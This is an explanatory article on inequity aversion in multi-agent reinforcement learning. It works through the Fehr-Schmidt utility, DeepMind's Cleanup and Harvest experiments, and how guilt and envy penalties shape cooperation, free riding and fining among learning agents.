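# Aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind in learning agents

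## The two aversions, the two kinds of game and the training reward

Inequity aversion is a dislike of differences between one's own earnings and those of others. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999) used it to explain why people do things that a purely selfish person would not, such as refusing a small share of a sum of money when refusing leaves both parties with nothing. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the same preference into learning agents, which are programs that play a game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they receive.

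Inequity aversion has two halves, each a term that lowers an agent's reward. Aversion to being ahead (technically advantageous inequity aversion, loosely guilt) applies when the agent earns more than others. Aversion to being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion, loosely envy) applies when it earns less. A designer can include either term without the other, and the two push agents towards quite different behaviour.

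Selfish learning agents do badly in games where each player's gain conflicts with the group's. An inequity penalty sometimes fixes this, depending on the game, the size of the penalty, and whether the agent is averse to being ahead or to being behind. It is harder to say whether an aversion to being ahead would last in an agent that is always ahead, if training or selection could act on the aversion itself. The answers to both questions depend on the details of how the penalty works.

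### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given the observation. Training makes an action more likely when more reward follows it than the agent predicted, and less likely when less follows. A3C, the algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used, learns both the policy and the predictions in one neural network.

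Training maximises a discounted sum of all future rewards, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 points.

Late consequences are hard to learn from, partly because of discounting but mostly because they are hard to trace to the act that caused them. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point at once. The loss of all the apples that would have grown there is spread over hundreds of steps and falls on every player. It is also mixed up with the effects of thousands of other actions by players who are themselves still learning. Linking an act to such a loss is the problem of credit assignment, which Hughes and colleagues list as one of two obstacles to cooperation. The other is collective action. The players have to arrive at policies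 that fit together, and there are many ways to settle into an outcome that is bad for everybody.

The extrinsic reward is the reward an agent gets from the game itself. During training, a designer can add an intrinsic reward to steer what the agent learns. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides intrinsic rewards into those that concern the agent alone or its influence, such as curiosity, and those modelled on social emotions, such as envy, guilt and empathy. The inequity penalties belong to the social group.

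The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the two rewards, so it cannot distinguish the reward for an apple from the absence of a guilt penalty. It changes only the policy. The penalty weights stay fixed at the values the designer chose, so an agent can get better at avoiding the penalty but cannot learn to reduce the weights. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolving a population of learning agents would produce inequity aversion without a designer.

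### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

Let n players end up with payoffs x₁ to xₙ. Fehr and Schmidt give player i the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far i is behind each player who has more, and α is the weight on it. The second adds up how far i is ahead of each player who has less, with weight β. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages over the other players, so that the same weights mean roughly the same thing in a small group and a large one.

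Suppose three agents earn 2, 5 and 8, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The agent earning 5 is 3 behind the richest, which lowers its utility by 1 × 3/2 = 1.5. It is also 3 ahead of the poorest, which lowers its utility by 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Its utility is therefore 5 − 1.5 − 0.75 = 2.75.

With the same weights, the agent with 8 has a utility of 8 − 0.5 × (3 + 6)/2 = 5.75, and the agent with 2 has a utility of 2 − (3 + 6)/2 = −2.5. The agent with 2 would have a higher utility, 0, if all three agents had nothing.

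Both terms can only lower an agent's utility, so the agent avoids a penalty when everyone has the same amount but gets no bonus for fairness. Each agent compares only itself with the others. The agent with 5 loses utility because of its own distance from 2 and from 8, but the gap of 6 between the other two does not directly affect its utility.

The weights are easier to judge as rates of exchange. With two players, someone who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs 1 and closes the gap by 2. At β = 1, the same person would be willing to throw the dollar away just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt find that very implausible and require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will pay a dollar if this takes at least 1.25 dollars from the richer player, and they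 think some people in bargaining and public-goods experiments have weights that high. They also assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β never exceeds α.

Group size changes these rates a little, even though the formula averages over the other players. By the formula, a player who is ahead of everyone in a group of five breaks even on giving one dollar to one other player when β = 0.8, compared with 0.5 in a two-player game. The gift closes one gap by $2 and three gaps by $1, an average of $1.25.

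### Altruism, spite and concern for the total

Inequity aversion is a preference about differences between agents' rewards, so an agent that has it will sometimes act kindly and sometimes not.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, distinguish aversion to being ahead or behind from two other preferences that researchers give to learning agents, both of which respond to the levels of outcomes. A purely benevolent agent gains whenever the others' average outcome rises, regardless of who is ahead. An agent with a social value orientation weighs its own outcome against the others' in a fixed proportion set by an angle. At 0 degrees it counts only its own outcome, and at 45 degrees it counts both equally.

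Go back to the agent with 5 and let the richest agent earn one point more. A benevolent agent in that seat gains. The inequity-averse one loses 0.5, since it is now further behind. If the richest agent loses a point instead, the inequity-averse agent gains 0.5, and here it looks just like a spiteful one. The poorest agent tells them apart. When that agent drops from 2 to 1, a spiteful agent gains and the inequity-averse one loses another 0.25, because the gap in its own favour has grown. (A taste for being ahead would be a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out of the model, since they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments considered.)

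Concern for the group's total reward also differs from inequity aversion. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) use it as one of their baselines in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, where every agent receives the average of all agents' rewards and so learns to maximise the sum. Such an agent would be indifferent between earnings of 2, 5, 8 and earnings of 5, 5, 5. An inequity-averse agent in the middle would prefer the equal earnings, which raise its utility from 2.75 to 5. It would even prefer 4, 4, 4 to 2, 5, 8, because its utility would be 4, although the group would earn three points less. Inequity aversion can therefore favour waste, and it does in some of the experiments.

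Hughes and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for the group's total fails in practice because of the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that receives a share of everyone's reward is rewarded for work it had no part in and may learn to do very little. The problem gets worse as the group grows. Rewarding the total would also have defeated their purpose, which was to see whether cooperation can arise among agents that each have their own reward.

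### Cleanup and Harvest

In a public-goods game, each player can give up some of its own reward to supply something that all the players share. Somebody has to contribute, but each player is tempted to leave it to the others. In a commons game, each player gains by taking from a shared resource that overuse destroys. Preserving the resource requires everybody to hold back, even though each player is tempted to take. A free rider is an agent that benefits from the others' cooperation without cooperating itself.

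Hughes and colleagues built one game of each kind. Both are grid worlds with five agents. Each agent sees the 15 by 15 cells around it, can move, turn and fire beams, and gets one point for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, the public-goods game, apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies it. Waste collects in the river. New waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and at saturation none grow at all. Every episode begins just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. An agent cleans with a special beam that removes waste. The game pays nothing for this, and an agent at the river is not in the field eating. (The appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125 times the waste level, which would make dirty water good for apples. The main text has the direction right.)

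In Harvest, the commons game, there is nothing to clean. Apples grow back near other apples, and the chance that an empty cell regrows at a given step depends on how many apples lie within two cells of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait, if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

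An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A patch with one apple left can recover if the agents spare that apple, because several empty cells are close enough to it to grow new ones, and each new apple raises the chances of the cells around it. At first, though, each empty cell grows apples at a tenth of the rate it would in a dense patch. A patch with no apples left grows no more until the next episode. The group does best when agents pick from the dense patches and spare the sparse ones, but each agent does better in the short term by eating whatever is in front of it.

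Both games also let any agent fine another by hitting it with a second beam. A hit takes 1 point from the agent that fired and 50 from its target, and a miss takes nothing from either. Nobody receives these points, so each hit lowers the collective return (the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode) by 51.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas. No one can write down the cooperative and selfish policies for worlds like these, so they changed the environment to produce each kind of behavior. In Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to keep them cleaning. They then compared what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of cooperators among the others. Both games met their three conditions for a social dilemma: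 everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect, an agent earns more under full cooperation than as the only cooperator, and an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate, or when many do.

Later papers use the same names for slightly different games. Mohamed and colleagues run 1,000-step episodes in both games (the 2018 paper states the length only for Harvest) and put seven agents in their commons game. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Harvest with ten agents and no fine, where a hit instead removes the target for 25 steps. Collective returns from different papers are therefore barely comparable.

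### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

The Fehr-Schmidt formula needs a single payoff for each player, but in Cleanup and Harvest agents earn rewards one at a time and at different moments. If the formula compared only the rewards of the current step, an agent would be ahead of everybody when it ate an apple and level with them again one step later, regardless of what each agent had earned before.

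Hughes and colleagues solved this with a reward trace for each agent, a running sum in which older rewards fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the extrinsic reward of agent j at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a further constant that sets how fast the past fades. The traces then take the place of the payoffs, and the reward that agent i trains on becomes

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

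with N the number of agents. Every agent can observe everyone's trace at every step, which is a generous assumption outside a simulation. In the account that Mohamed and colleagues give of the method, the traces restart with each episode, so a lead from the last episode does not carry over.

Equation (3) in the original paper contains a slip. Both traces inside the maximum in the β term have the index j, so the term as written compares agent j with itself. The first index should be i. Hughes and colleagues left the same slip in the conference proceedings version, but Demir and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both print the term correctly. The original's main text follows the standard convention, with α for the aversion to being behind and β for the aversion to being ahead, but the theoretical argument in its appendix swaps the two symbols.

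The two aversions are meant to change rewards early. An agent that neglects the river or strips a patch of apples pulls ahead of the others, and the β term lowers its reward as it does so, long before the damage reduces the group's harvest. The α term works indirectly, by lowering the reward of the agents that are falling behind while the offender could still learn from being fined. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system" for dilemmas that play out over time. The learning algorithm no longer has to link an act to its distant consequences, provided that a gap in recent earnings is a decent sign of bad behaviour.

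### Why the reported weights mislead

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is very small by the standards of the 1999 utility. With two players, it means that someone who is ahead would give up a dollar only if the other player gained at least $19.

But the 1999 utility charges for a gap once, at the end. The training reward charges for it at every step until the trace has faded. Follow one apple. An agent that is ahead of all four others eats it, its trace rises by 1, and so does each of the four gaps. The penalty at that step grows by β. One step later the apple still counts for γλ in the trace, and the agent pays βγλ. Then it pays β(γλ)², and so on. Over the life of the trace the apple costs

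β · (1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = β/(1 − γλ)

This sum follows from the published formula, but no paper reports it. Calculating it requires γ and λ, and the 2018 paper gives neither. Demir and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 in their runs. With those values, γλ is 0.891, the multiplier 1/(1 − γλ) is about 9.2, and the total penalty for the apple is 0.46. Discounting the later penalties, as the agent does in training, lowers the total to about 0.42. A weight of 0.05 therefore cancels slightly less than half of the apple's reward.

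That penalty is an upper bound, reached only if the agent stays ahead of all four others while the trace fades. If it is ahead of just one, the penalty for the apple is about 0.11, and if the others catch up, the penalty stops.

The answer also depends heavily on the two missing constants, γ and λ. At γλ = 0.95 the multiplier is 20, and the penalty to a leading agent for eating an apple exactly cancels the one-point reward. If the fading is any slower, a leading agent does better to leave apples alone, even ripe ones that nobody else will reach. Mohamed and colleagues saw this during tuning, when Cleanup agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. Without γ and λ, a reader can't tell from a published β whether an agent is mildly reluctant to eat or won't eat at all.

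The same multiplier applies to α. At α = 5 and with the borrowed constants, an agent that is behind all four others loses about 11.5 points when one of them eats an apple. When it eats an apple itself, it gains 1 point from the game and avoids about 46 points in penalties, as long as it stays behind. This gives the agent a strong incentive to eat apples rather than conserve them, so if aversion to being behind produces restraint in Harvest, it must do so through the fines.

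The trace also fades quickly. With γλ = 0.891 it halves every six steps, and after twenty steps only a tenth of an apple's contribution remains. In an episode of 1,000 steps, "ahead" therefore means something like "has eaten more in the last twenty steps". If an agent steadily earns a little more per step than every other agent, the gap between the traces settles at 9.2 times that difference and the penalty settles at 46% of the difference, however long the lead lasts.

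The best weights for fair-minded agents can differ from 5 and 0.05. Demir and colleagues searched for them again and settled on α = 3 and β = 0.05 in Harvest. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player points, they settled on α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The Coins weights violate the 1999 assumption that being behind weighs at least as much as being ahead.

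### Ways to close a gap

A penalty on a gap in rewards does not specify how the agent should close it. An agent that is ahead can raise the others' rewards or earn less itself, and one that is behind can earn more or harm the others. In both cases the first option adds something to the group, while the second may only destroy, but the formula distinguishes between them only by how much reward the agent gives up.

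Hughes and colleagues show some of these remedies in isolation, in three small games for two agents in separate rooms, where one agent has a button. In the first, all the apples are in the left room, and the left agent can press the button to send its uneaten apples to the right. In the second, the left agent has twice as many apples as the right one and can add apples to the right room without losing any of its own. The third starts with the same uneven division, but the right agent has the button, which removes the left agent's uneaten apples without giving them to anyone. A selfish agent has no reason to press any of the buttons, and the selfish baseline did not. Agents averse to being ahead pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even though pressing in the first could only lower their own earnings. Agents averse to being behind pressed the button in the third, although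 they gained nothing by it.

Prices decide which remedy an agent learns. Suppose that an agent ahead of everyone gives up c points by some act, and that each of the others gains b points from it. Every gap shrinks by b + c. With β* for the cumulative weight β/(1 − γλ), the act pays if β*(b + c) is more than c. At the 0.46 worked out above, each of the others has to gain about 1.2 points for every point given up. Merely earning less, with b = 0, pays only if β* is above 1. So there is a range of weights at which an agent that is ahead will help the others but will not burn its own earnings, and a range above it where it will do either. (This is again arithmetic, and it assumes that the agent stays ahead throughout.)

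An agent that is behind can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. With two players and α = 5, this is worthwhile even if the target leads by a single apple. With five players, the target has to be further ahead, because giving up the point also puts the agent one point further behind relative to each of the three bystanders. With the same borrowed constants and β at zero, an agent that was level with the bystanders benefits from the fine only when the target leads by a little more than three apples.

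Neither Cleanup nor Harvest lets an agent hand apples over, so an agent can raise the others' rewards only through the environment. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can do this by cleaning, which makes apples grow for everyone in the field and keeps the cleaner away from it. Both effects narrow the gap. An agent that is behind can fine the others, but a fine removes no waste. In Harvest, an agent that is ahead can do little except eat less, which may leave apples for others. One that is behind can eat faster, which ruins the commons, or fine whoever is eating fastest.

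## Aversion to being ahead and contributions to a public good

The effect of cleaning in Cleanup depends on where the waste lies, who else is cleaning and how many apples are left. Economists usually study a much simpler public-goods game, where they can calculate exactly who will contribute. Fehr and Schmidt did this for players with their utility function, and their results help explain what the learning agents later did in Cleanup.

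### When a contributor keeps contributing

Each of n players starts with y points and puts some of them, from none to all, into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays a points to every player, including the one who put it there. If player j contributes gⱼ, player i ends up with

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a · (g₁ + … + gₙ)

Each of the n players receives a return a, between 1/n and 1, on every point contributed. A contributor loses 1 − a on each point, but the group gains because the n returns add up to more than 1. A selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. With five players, 10 points each and a = 0.4, everyone ends up with 20 points if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes.

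Suppose that everyone is contributing the same amount and one player considers holding back a point. This saves the player 1 − a. The pot pays everyone equally, so it has no effect on the gaps between players, and holding back a point puts the player exactly one point ahead of each of the others. The penalty for that is β. The player keeps contributing if β is at least 1 − a, or in other words if

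a + β ≥ 1

The weight α plays no part, because nobody is ahead of this player. At a = 0.4, β has to be at least 0.6.

Fehr and Schmidt's fourth proposition begins with the opposite case, in which a player's a + β is below 1. Such a player gives nothing, whatever the others do. Giving a point reduces the player's penalties by at most β, and by that much only if the player is ahead of everybody.

### What free riders do to the condition

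Now let k of the n players give nothing while the rest each give the same amount. A contributor who holds back one point saves 1 − a, as before. It also closes the gap to each of the k free riders by a point, which saves αk/(n − 1). But it pulls a point ahead of each of the other n − 1 − k contributors, which costs β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1). It keeps contributing if the cost is at least as large as the two savings:

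β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1) ≥ (1 − a) + αk/(n − 1)

Collecting the terms in k gives

k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β)

The left side is the proportion of free riders among the other players. Free riders weaken the motive to give because they leave a contributor with fewer people to feel guilty towards and because they add envy.

With n = 5, a = 0.4 and β = 0.8, the right side is 0.2/(α + 0.8). At α = 0 it equals 0.25, which is one free rider among the four others. At α = 0.5 it drops to 0.15, so the contributors can't tolerate even one. The table shows the same example with 10 points each, where the contributors give everything. The last two columns give the net penalty a contributor avoids per point it gives.

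| Free riders | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Penalty avoided at α = 0 | Penalty avoided at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 0.20 | −0.175 |

Giving a point costs 0.6, so a contributor stops when the penalty it avoids by giving is less than 0.6. With one free rider and α = 0, the cost and the avoided penalty are equal, and the contributor is indifferent. Any aversion to being behind then ends its contributions. At α = 0.5, β would have to be about 0.97 for the contributors to keep giving despite one free rider.

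The third part of Fehr and Schmidt's proposition contains the same condition, stated as a strict inequality, though their proof allows equality. Their model also assumes that β never exceeds α, which rules out both versions of the example. If α is at least 0.8, the right side is at most 0.125. A single free rider makes the left side, k/(n − 1), equal to 0.25, so the condition fails. By the second part of the proposition, under their assumptions, nobody gives anything if k/(n − 1) is more than a/2, which is 0.2 here. One selfish player therefore stops the other four from giving.

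Even when the condition holds, agents may not contribute. Everyone giving nothing is always an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose points and fall behind everyone else. Any common level of giving between zero and y can also be an equilibrium. The theory identifies which levels a group could sustain but does not explain how the group would reach them.

This gap shows up with human players. From bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt estimated that 40% of people have a β of about 0.6, 30% have 0.25 and 30% have 0. In a typical experiment with four players and a = 0.5, one player with a β below 0.5 ends all giving, so only 2.6% of randomly drawn groups (0.4 to the fourth power) could sustain contributions. In the experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the final round, which they consider a reasonable fit. But Wolff (2017) finds, using people's revealed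 preferences, that equilibria with positive contributions exist far more often than these estimates imply. If so, many groups have enough guilt to sustain contributions but still fail to.

### Two players and an uncertain partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get R if they both cooperate and P if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S.

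Suppose the partner cooperates. Cooperating in return gives R with no gap. Defecting gives T but puts the agent T − S ahead, so its utility is T − β(T − S). The agent returns cooperation if

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.4. The condition is equivalent to the earlier one because the prisoner's dilemma is a public-goods game with two players who give everything or nothing. In that game, T − R equals (1 − a)y and T − S equals y, so the threshold is again 1 − a.

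An agent that has to choose at the same time as its partner can't be sure of cooperation. In an appendix, Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works out the choice of an inequity-averse player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. The player cooperates if

qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)]/(T − S)

At q = 1 this becomes the threshold above. At q = 0 the left side can't be positive while the right side is, so nobody cooperates with a partner who is certain to defect. Between these values, α also matters, because a player who cooperates may be exploited. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with β = 0.8 and no aversion to being behind cooperates if the partner is at least 33% likely to do so. The required probability rises to 64% at α = 0.5, 75% at α = 1 and 91% at α = 4. A player who feels enough guilt to return cooperation may therefore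 still defect if it is averse to being behind and unsure what its partner will do.

In Hashidate's main model, where players are altruistic rather than inequity-averse, expectations of cooperation can also be self-fulfilling. If players lose more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by exploiting a cooperator, they are more willing to cooperate when they expect others to, so the same population can settle on everyone cooperating or on nobody cooperating. Hashidate argues that this carries over to inequity aversion, and gives an example with one equilibrium in which nobody cooperates and a stable one in which 86% do. But the example spreads β evenly between 0 and 3, although the model requires β to be below 1. If β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, and nothing else changes, only the equilibrium without cooperation remains. The argument therefore works only for a population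 that is more averse to being ahead than this. For example, both kinds of equilibrium would exist if everyone had a β of 0.8 and little aversion to being behind.

People's choices change with the threshold. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who held T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The table shows their results alongside the β that each version requires and the proportion of people whose β is at least that high, according to Fehr and Schmidt's estimates.

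| R | Lowest β that returns cooperation | People with that β, as estimated in 1999 | Subjects who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 40% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 70% | 60% |

Cooperation rises as the threshold falls, as the theory predicts. But in two of the four versions, more people cooperated than the estimates allow, even though the estimates assume that every subject was certain of the partner's cooperation, which raises the predicted rate. Either more people feel strong guilt than Fehr and Schmidt thought, or some subjects cooperated for other reasons. Altruism would also produce more cooperation as R rises, so the experiment doesn't show which motive caused the increase.

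A player who moves second has no such uncertainty. Fehr and Schmidt point out that even a selfish first mover should cooperate if the second mover's β is above the threshold, because the second mover will match the first mover's choice. Consistent with this, Teyssier (2010), in *Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games*, found that human second movers who were averse to being ahead did less free riding and reciprocated more than others. First movers who disliked risk contributed less, which makes sense if contributing first means risking that the other player won't reciprocate.

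### The Cleanup experiment

Learning agents don't solve these inequalities, so experiments are needed to show whether they find the cooperative outcome. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier version of the DeepMind paper, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on Cleanup. Each agent learned separately, from 24 copies of the game running in parallel. The comparison group was plain A3C learners, which received only the game's own reward. The researchers measured the collective return, the amount of waste cleaned and the equality of the agents' earnings (one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal earnings).

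Groups of five agents averse to being ahead earned a higher collective return than the plain learners. In the solutions they found, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues show the returns only as curves, but a later paper, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), lists final collective rewards in Cleanup of 89 for plain A3C and 275 for the inequity-averse agents, about three times as much. It doesn't report how much the runs varied.

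Two cleaners out of five is fewer than the one-shot theory suggests. In the linear game, with n = 5 and α = 0, two contributors keep giving alongside three free riders only if a is at least 0.75, even with β at its limit of 1. But Cleanup isn't linear. Waste appears at a limited rate, so once two agents keep up with it, a third probably has little left to clean. If the three eaters earn about the same, each also incurs only half the full guilt penalty, because it is ahead of only two of the four others. With the constants borrowed earlier from Demir and colleagues, this penalty is about 0.23 points per apple, so eating is still well worth it.

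Hughes and colleagues attribute the improvement to how directly the penalty encourages cleaning, which is the fastest way for an agent that is ahead to reduce the penalty. Agents should discover this quickly through trial and error.

Their appendix adds a simple model of the short term, before cleaning has had time to affect the supply of apples. A free rider earns more than a cleaner, but if it is averse to being ahead, it incurs a penalty proportional to its lead over the group average. More cleaners lower that average, which increases the penalty. With enough cleaners, free riding becomes worse than cleaning even in the short term.

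This is the free-rider condition from the linear game with a = 0 and α = 0, since a cleaner gets nothing back in the short term. The condition requires β to be at least 1, even if everybody else is cleaning. With the borrowed constants the cumulative weight is only 0.46, so the short-term model alone would not predict cooperation. Some of the motive would then have to come from the apples that cleaning produces for both the cleaner and the others. This is an inference from the published formulas, and nobody can check it without the original constants.

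The model also needs some agents to be cleaning already. Until an agent eats something, all reward traces and penalties are zero, so guilt can't motivate the first agent to clean. Cleanup avoids this problem because the field stays empty until somebody cleans, so even a selfish agent has a reason to do some cleaning. Hughes and colleagues say that the earliest behaviour agents learn in Cleanup includes several cooperators. Guilt can then preserve this existing cooperation.

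All this depends on agents seeing one another's reward traces. Mohamed and colleagues built an inequity-averse variant for agents that can't observe others' rewards. Agents without memory earned nothing in Cleanup when they used this variant.

### Why aversion to being behind did not help

Groups averse to being behind did not cooperate more than plain learners in Cleanup. Theory predicts this for the linear game without fines, where aversion to being behind (α) can only give a contributor a reason to stop. But agents in Cleanup can fine each other, and the theory's predictions are very different when fines are possible.

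Fehr and Schmidt analyse a version of the linear game with a second stage, in which players see who contributed and can pay to take points from others. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with four players and a = 0.4, about 80% of subjects contributed everything in the final round when fines were available. Without fines, most of the same subjects gave close to nothing. In the theory, envy makes the threat of a fine credible, because a contributor who is behind will pay to take points from a free rider. One such player can be enough to make a group of selfish players contribute, if taking away a point costs less than α/((n − 1)(1 + α)).

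The fine in Cleanup easily meets that condition. An agent gives up 1 point to take away 50, or 0.02 per point, and the limit with five players and α = 5 is 0.21. So the agents had a strong enough motive to fine free riders. But in the theory, the enforcer must also satisfy a + β ≥ 1, or it would free ride too. An agent with no aversion to being ahead (β = 0) can't satisfy this, because a is below 1.

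Hughes and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on learning. Fines may push agents to explore new behaviour, but they don't directly make cleaning more attractive. A player in the one-shot theory knows that contributing avoids a fine, whereas a learning agent only finds that it lost 50 points while standing in the field. It could respond by avoiding the agent that fined it. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

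### Delaying the penalty

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. They repeated the Cleanup experiment with agents averse to being ahead, but delayed the intrinsic reward, and the benefit disappeared. They take this as a sign that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment.

The control rules out some simpler explanations. If the penalty had helped only by making apples less valuable overall, or by adding noise that led agents to explore more, a late penalty should have helped too.

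It is weaker evidence that agents were having trouble with the long delay between neglecting the river and losing apples, because almost any intrinsic reward would stop working if it arrived at the wrong time, whatever problem it was meant to solve. A late penalty is no longer linked to the act that caused it, and it can also discourage the wrong act. An agent that eats and then walks to the river might receive the penalty for eating while it is cleaning, and so learn to clean less. A more direct test would shorten the delay between neglect and damage in the game itself. If that delay is the problem, plain learners should then do much better and the penalty should add less.

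### Guilty agents are easy to exploit

Aversion to being ahead led to cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and give as evidence that cooperation needed a homogeneous guilty population. Elsewhere they say it needed only a large proportion of guilty agents. They treat the mix of agents as another setting the designer has to get right, particularly in games where players' outcomes are unequal.

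The weakness comes from the β term, which is zero whenever an agent is behind. An agent averse only to being ahead is therefore not penalized for cleaning while others eat, and only the loss of its own apples might stop it. A selfish agent is not penalized for being ahead, so it can leave the cleaning to others for as long as they keep doing it. In the linear example, a selfish agent alongside four contributors earns 26, compared with 20 if it contributes too, while each contributor drops from 20 to 16.

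Selfish agents also weaken the guilt of the others, as the free-rider condition showed. With β = 0.8, two selfish agents are enough to make the other three stop contributing, even if those three feel no envy and would each earn more by continuing together (12 points) than by all stopping (10).

Adding some aversion to being behind would make the agents harder to exploit, because they would stop contributing sooner, but it would also make cooperation more fragile. At α = 0.5, the four contributors stop as soon as one agent free rides. The free rider then drops from 26 points to 10, but the contributors also drop, from 16 points each to 10.

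## Aversion to being behind and restraint in a commons

Aversion to being behind did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. In Harvest it helped far more than aversion to being ahead, because it gave agents a reason to fine whoever was eating fastest. But fines destroy points, and an agent can be ahead without having harmed anything, so it is debatable how much of the improvement is cooperation.

### Why guilt teaches little restraint

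In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead has usually been eating while others cleaned. In Harvest, all the agents do the same thing, and which one is ahead depends largely on where the apples are. Suppose agent A stands in a dense patch and eats four apples in four steps. The patch soon grows back. Agent B crosses the map and eats the last apple in a sparse patch, where nothing will grow again until the next episode. A is further ahead, so it incurs the larger penalty, although B did the lasting damage. Hughes and colleagues call the penalty a noisy signal in this game because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly.

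The penalty is also the same whether an apple comes from a full patch or is the last one in its area, so the agent can't learn from it which apples to spare. With the constants borrowed earlier from Demir and colleagues, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses up to 0.46 points per apple, which still leaves every apple worth eating.

An agent could also close the gap by leaving apples to multiply for the others, but that help comes late. If it spares the last apple in a patch, at most twelve empty cells are close enough to regrow, each with a probability of 0.005 per step, so the first new apple takes about 17 steps on average. By then only 14% of the agent's lead is left in the reward traces, and most of the penalty that the new apple could have reduced is already gone. Another agent may eat the spared apple in the meantime, and then the patch dies anyway.

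Hughes and colleagues add that guilt works only when there is some early cooperation to preserve, as there was in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat, so there is little restraint to preserve.

### Fining whoever is ahead

Aversion to being behind leads agents to restrain others with the fining beam, though it gives them no reason to hold back themselves. When one agent eats quickly, its trace rises above the others', and any agent averse to being behind starts to lose reward. Fining the leader closes the gap. The leader loses 50 points shortly after eating and learns to avoid whatever it was doing.

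Take one such decision, with five agents and α = 5. An agent is 10 points behind one other agent and level with the remaining three. Its penalty at each step is

5/4 × 10 = 12.5

If it fines the leader, it gives up 1 point and the leader loses 50. The leader is now 39 points behind it and drops out of the calculation. The three others are each 1 point ahead, because firing cost the agent a point, so the penalty becomes

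5/4 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3.75

For one point of reward, the agent has reduced that step's penalty by 8.75. The penalty stays lower until the traces fade, and with the borrowed constants the total reduction is about 80 points if nobody earns anything in the meantime. A weight of β = 0.05 would hardly discourage the agent, since being 39 points ahead of one other agent adds a penalty of only about 0.5 per step.

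Ten points is a large gap, since with the same constants even an agent that eats an apple at every step never gets its trace above 9.2. But a fine becomes worthwhile at a gap of just over three, which an agent reaches by eating four apples in a row while the others eat none.

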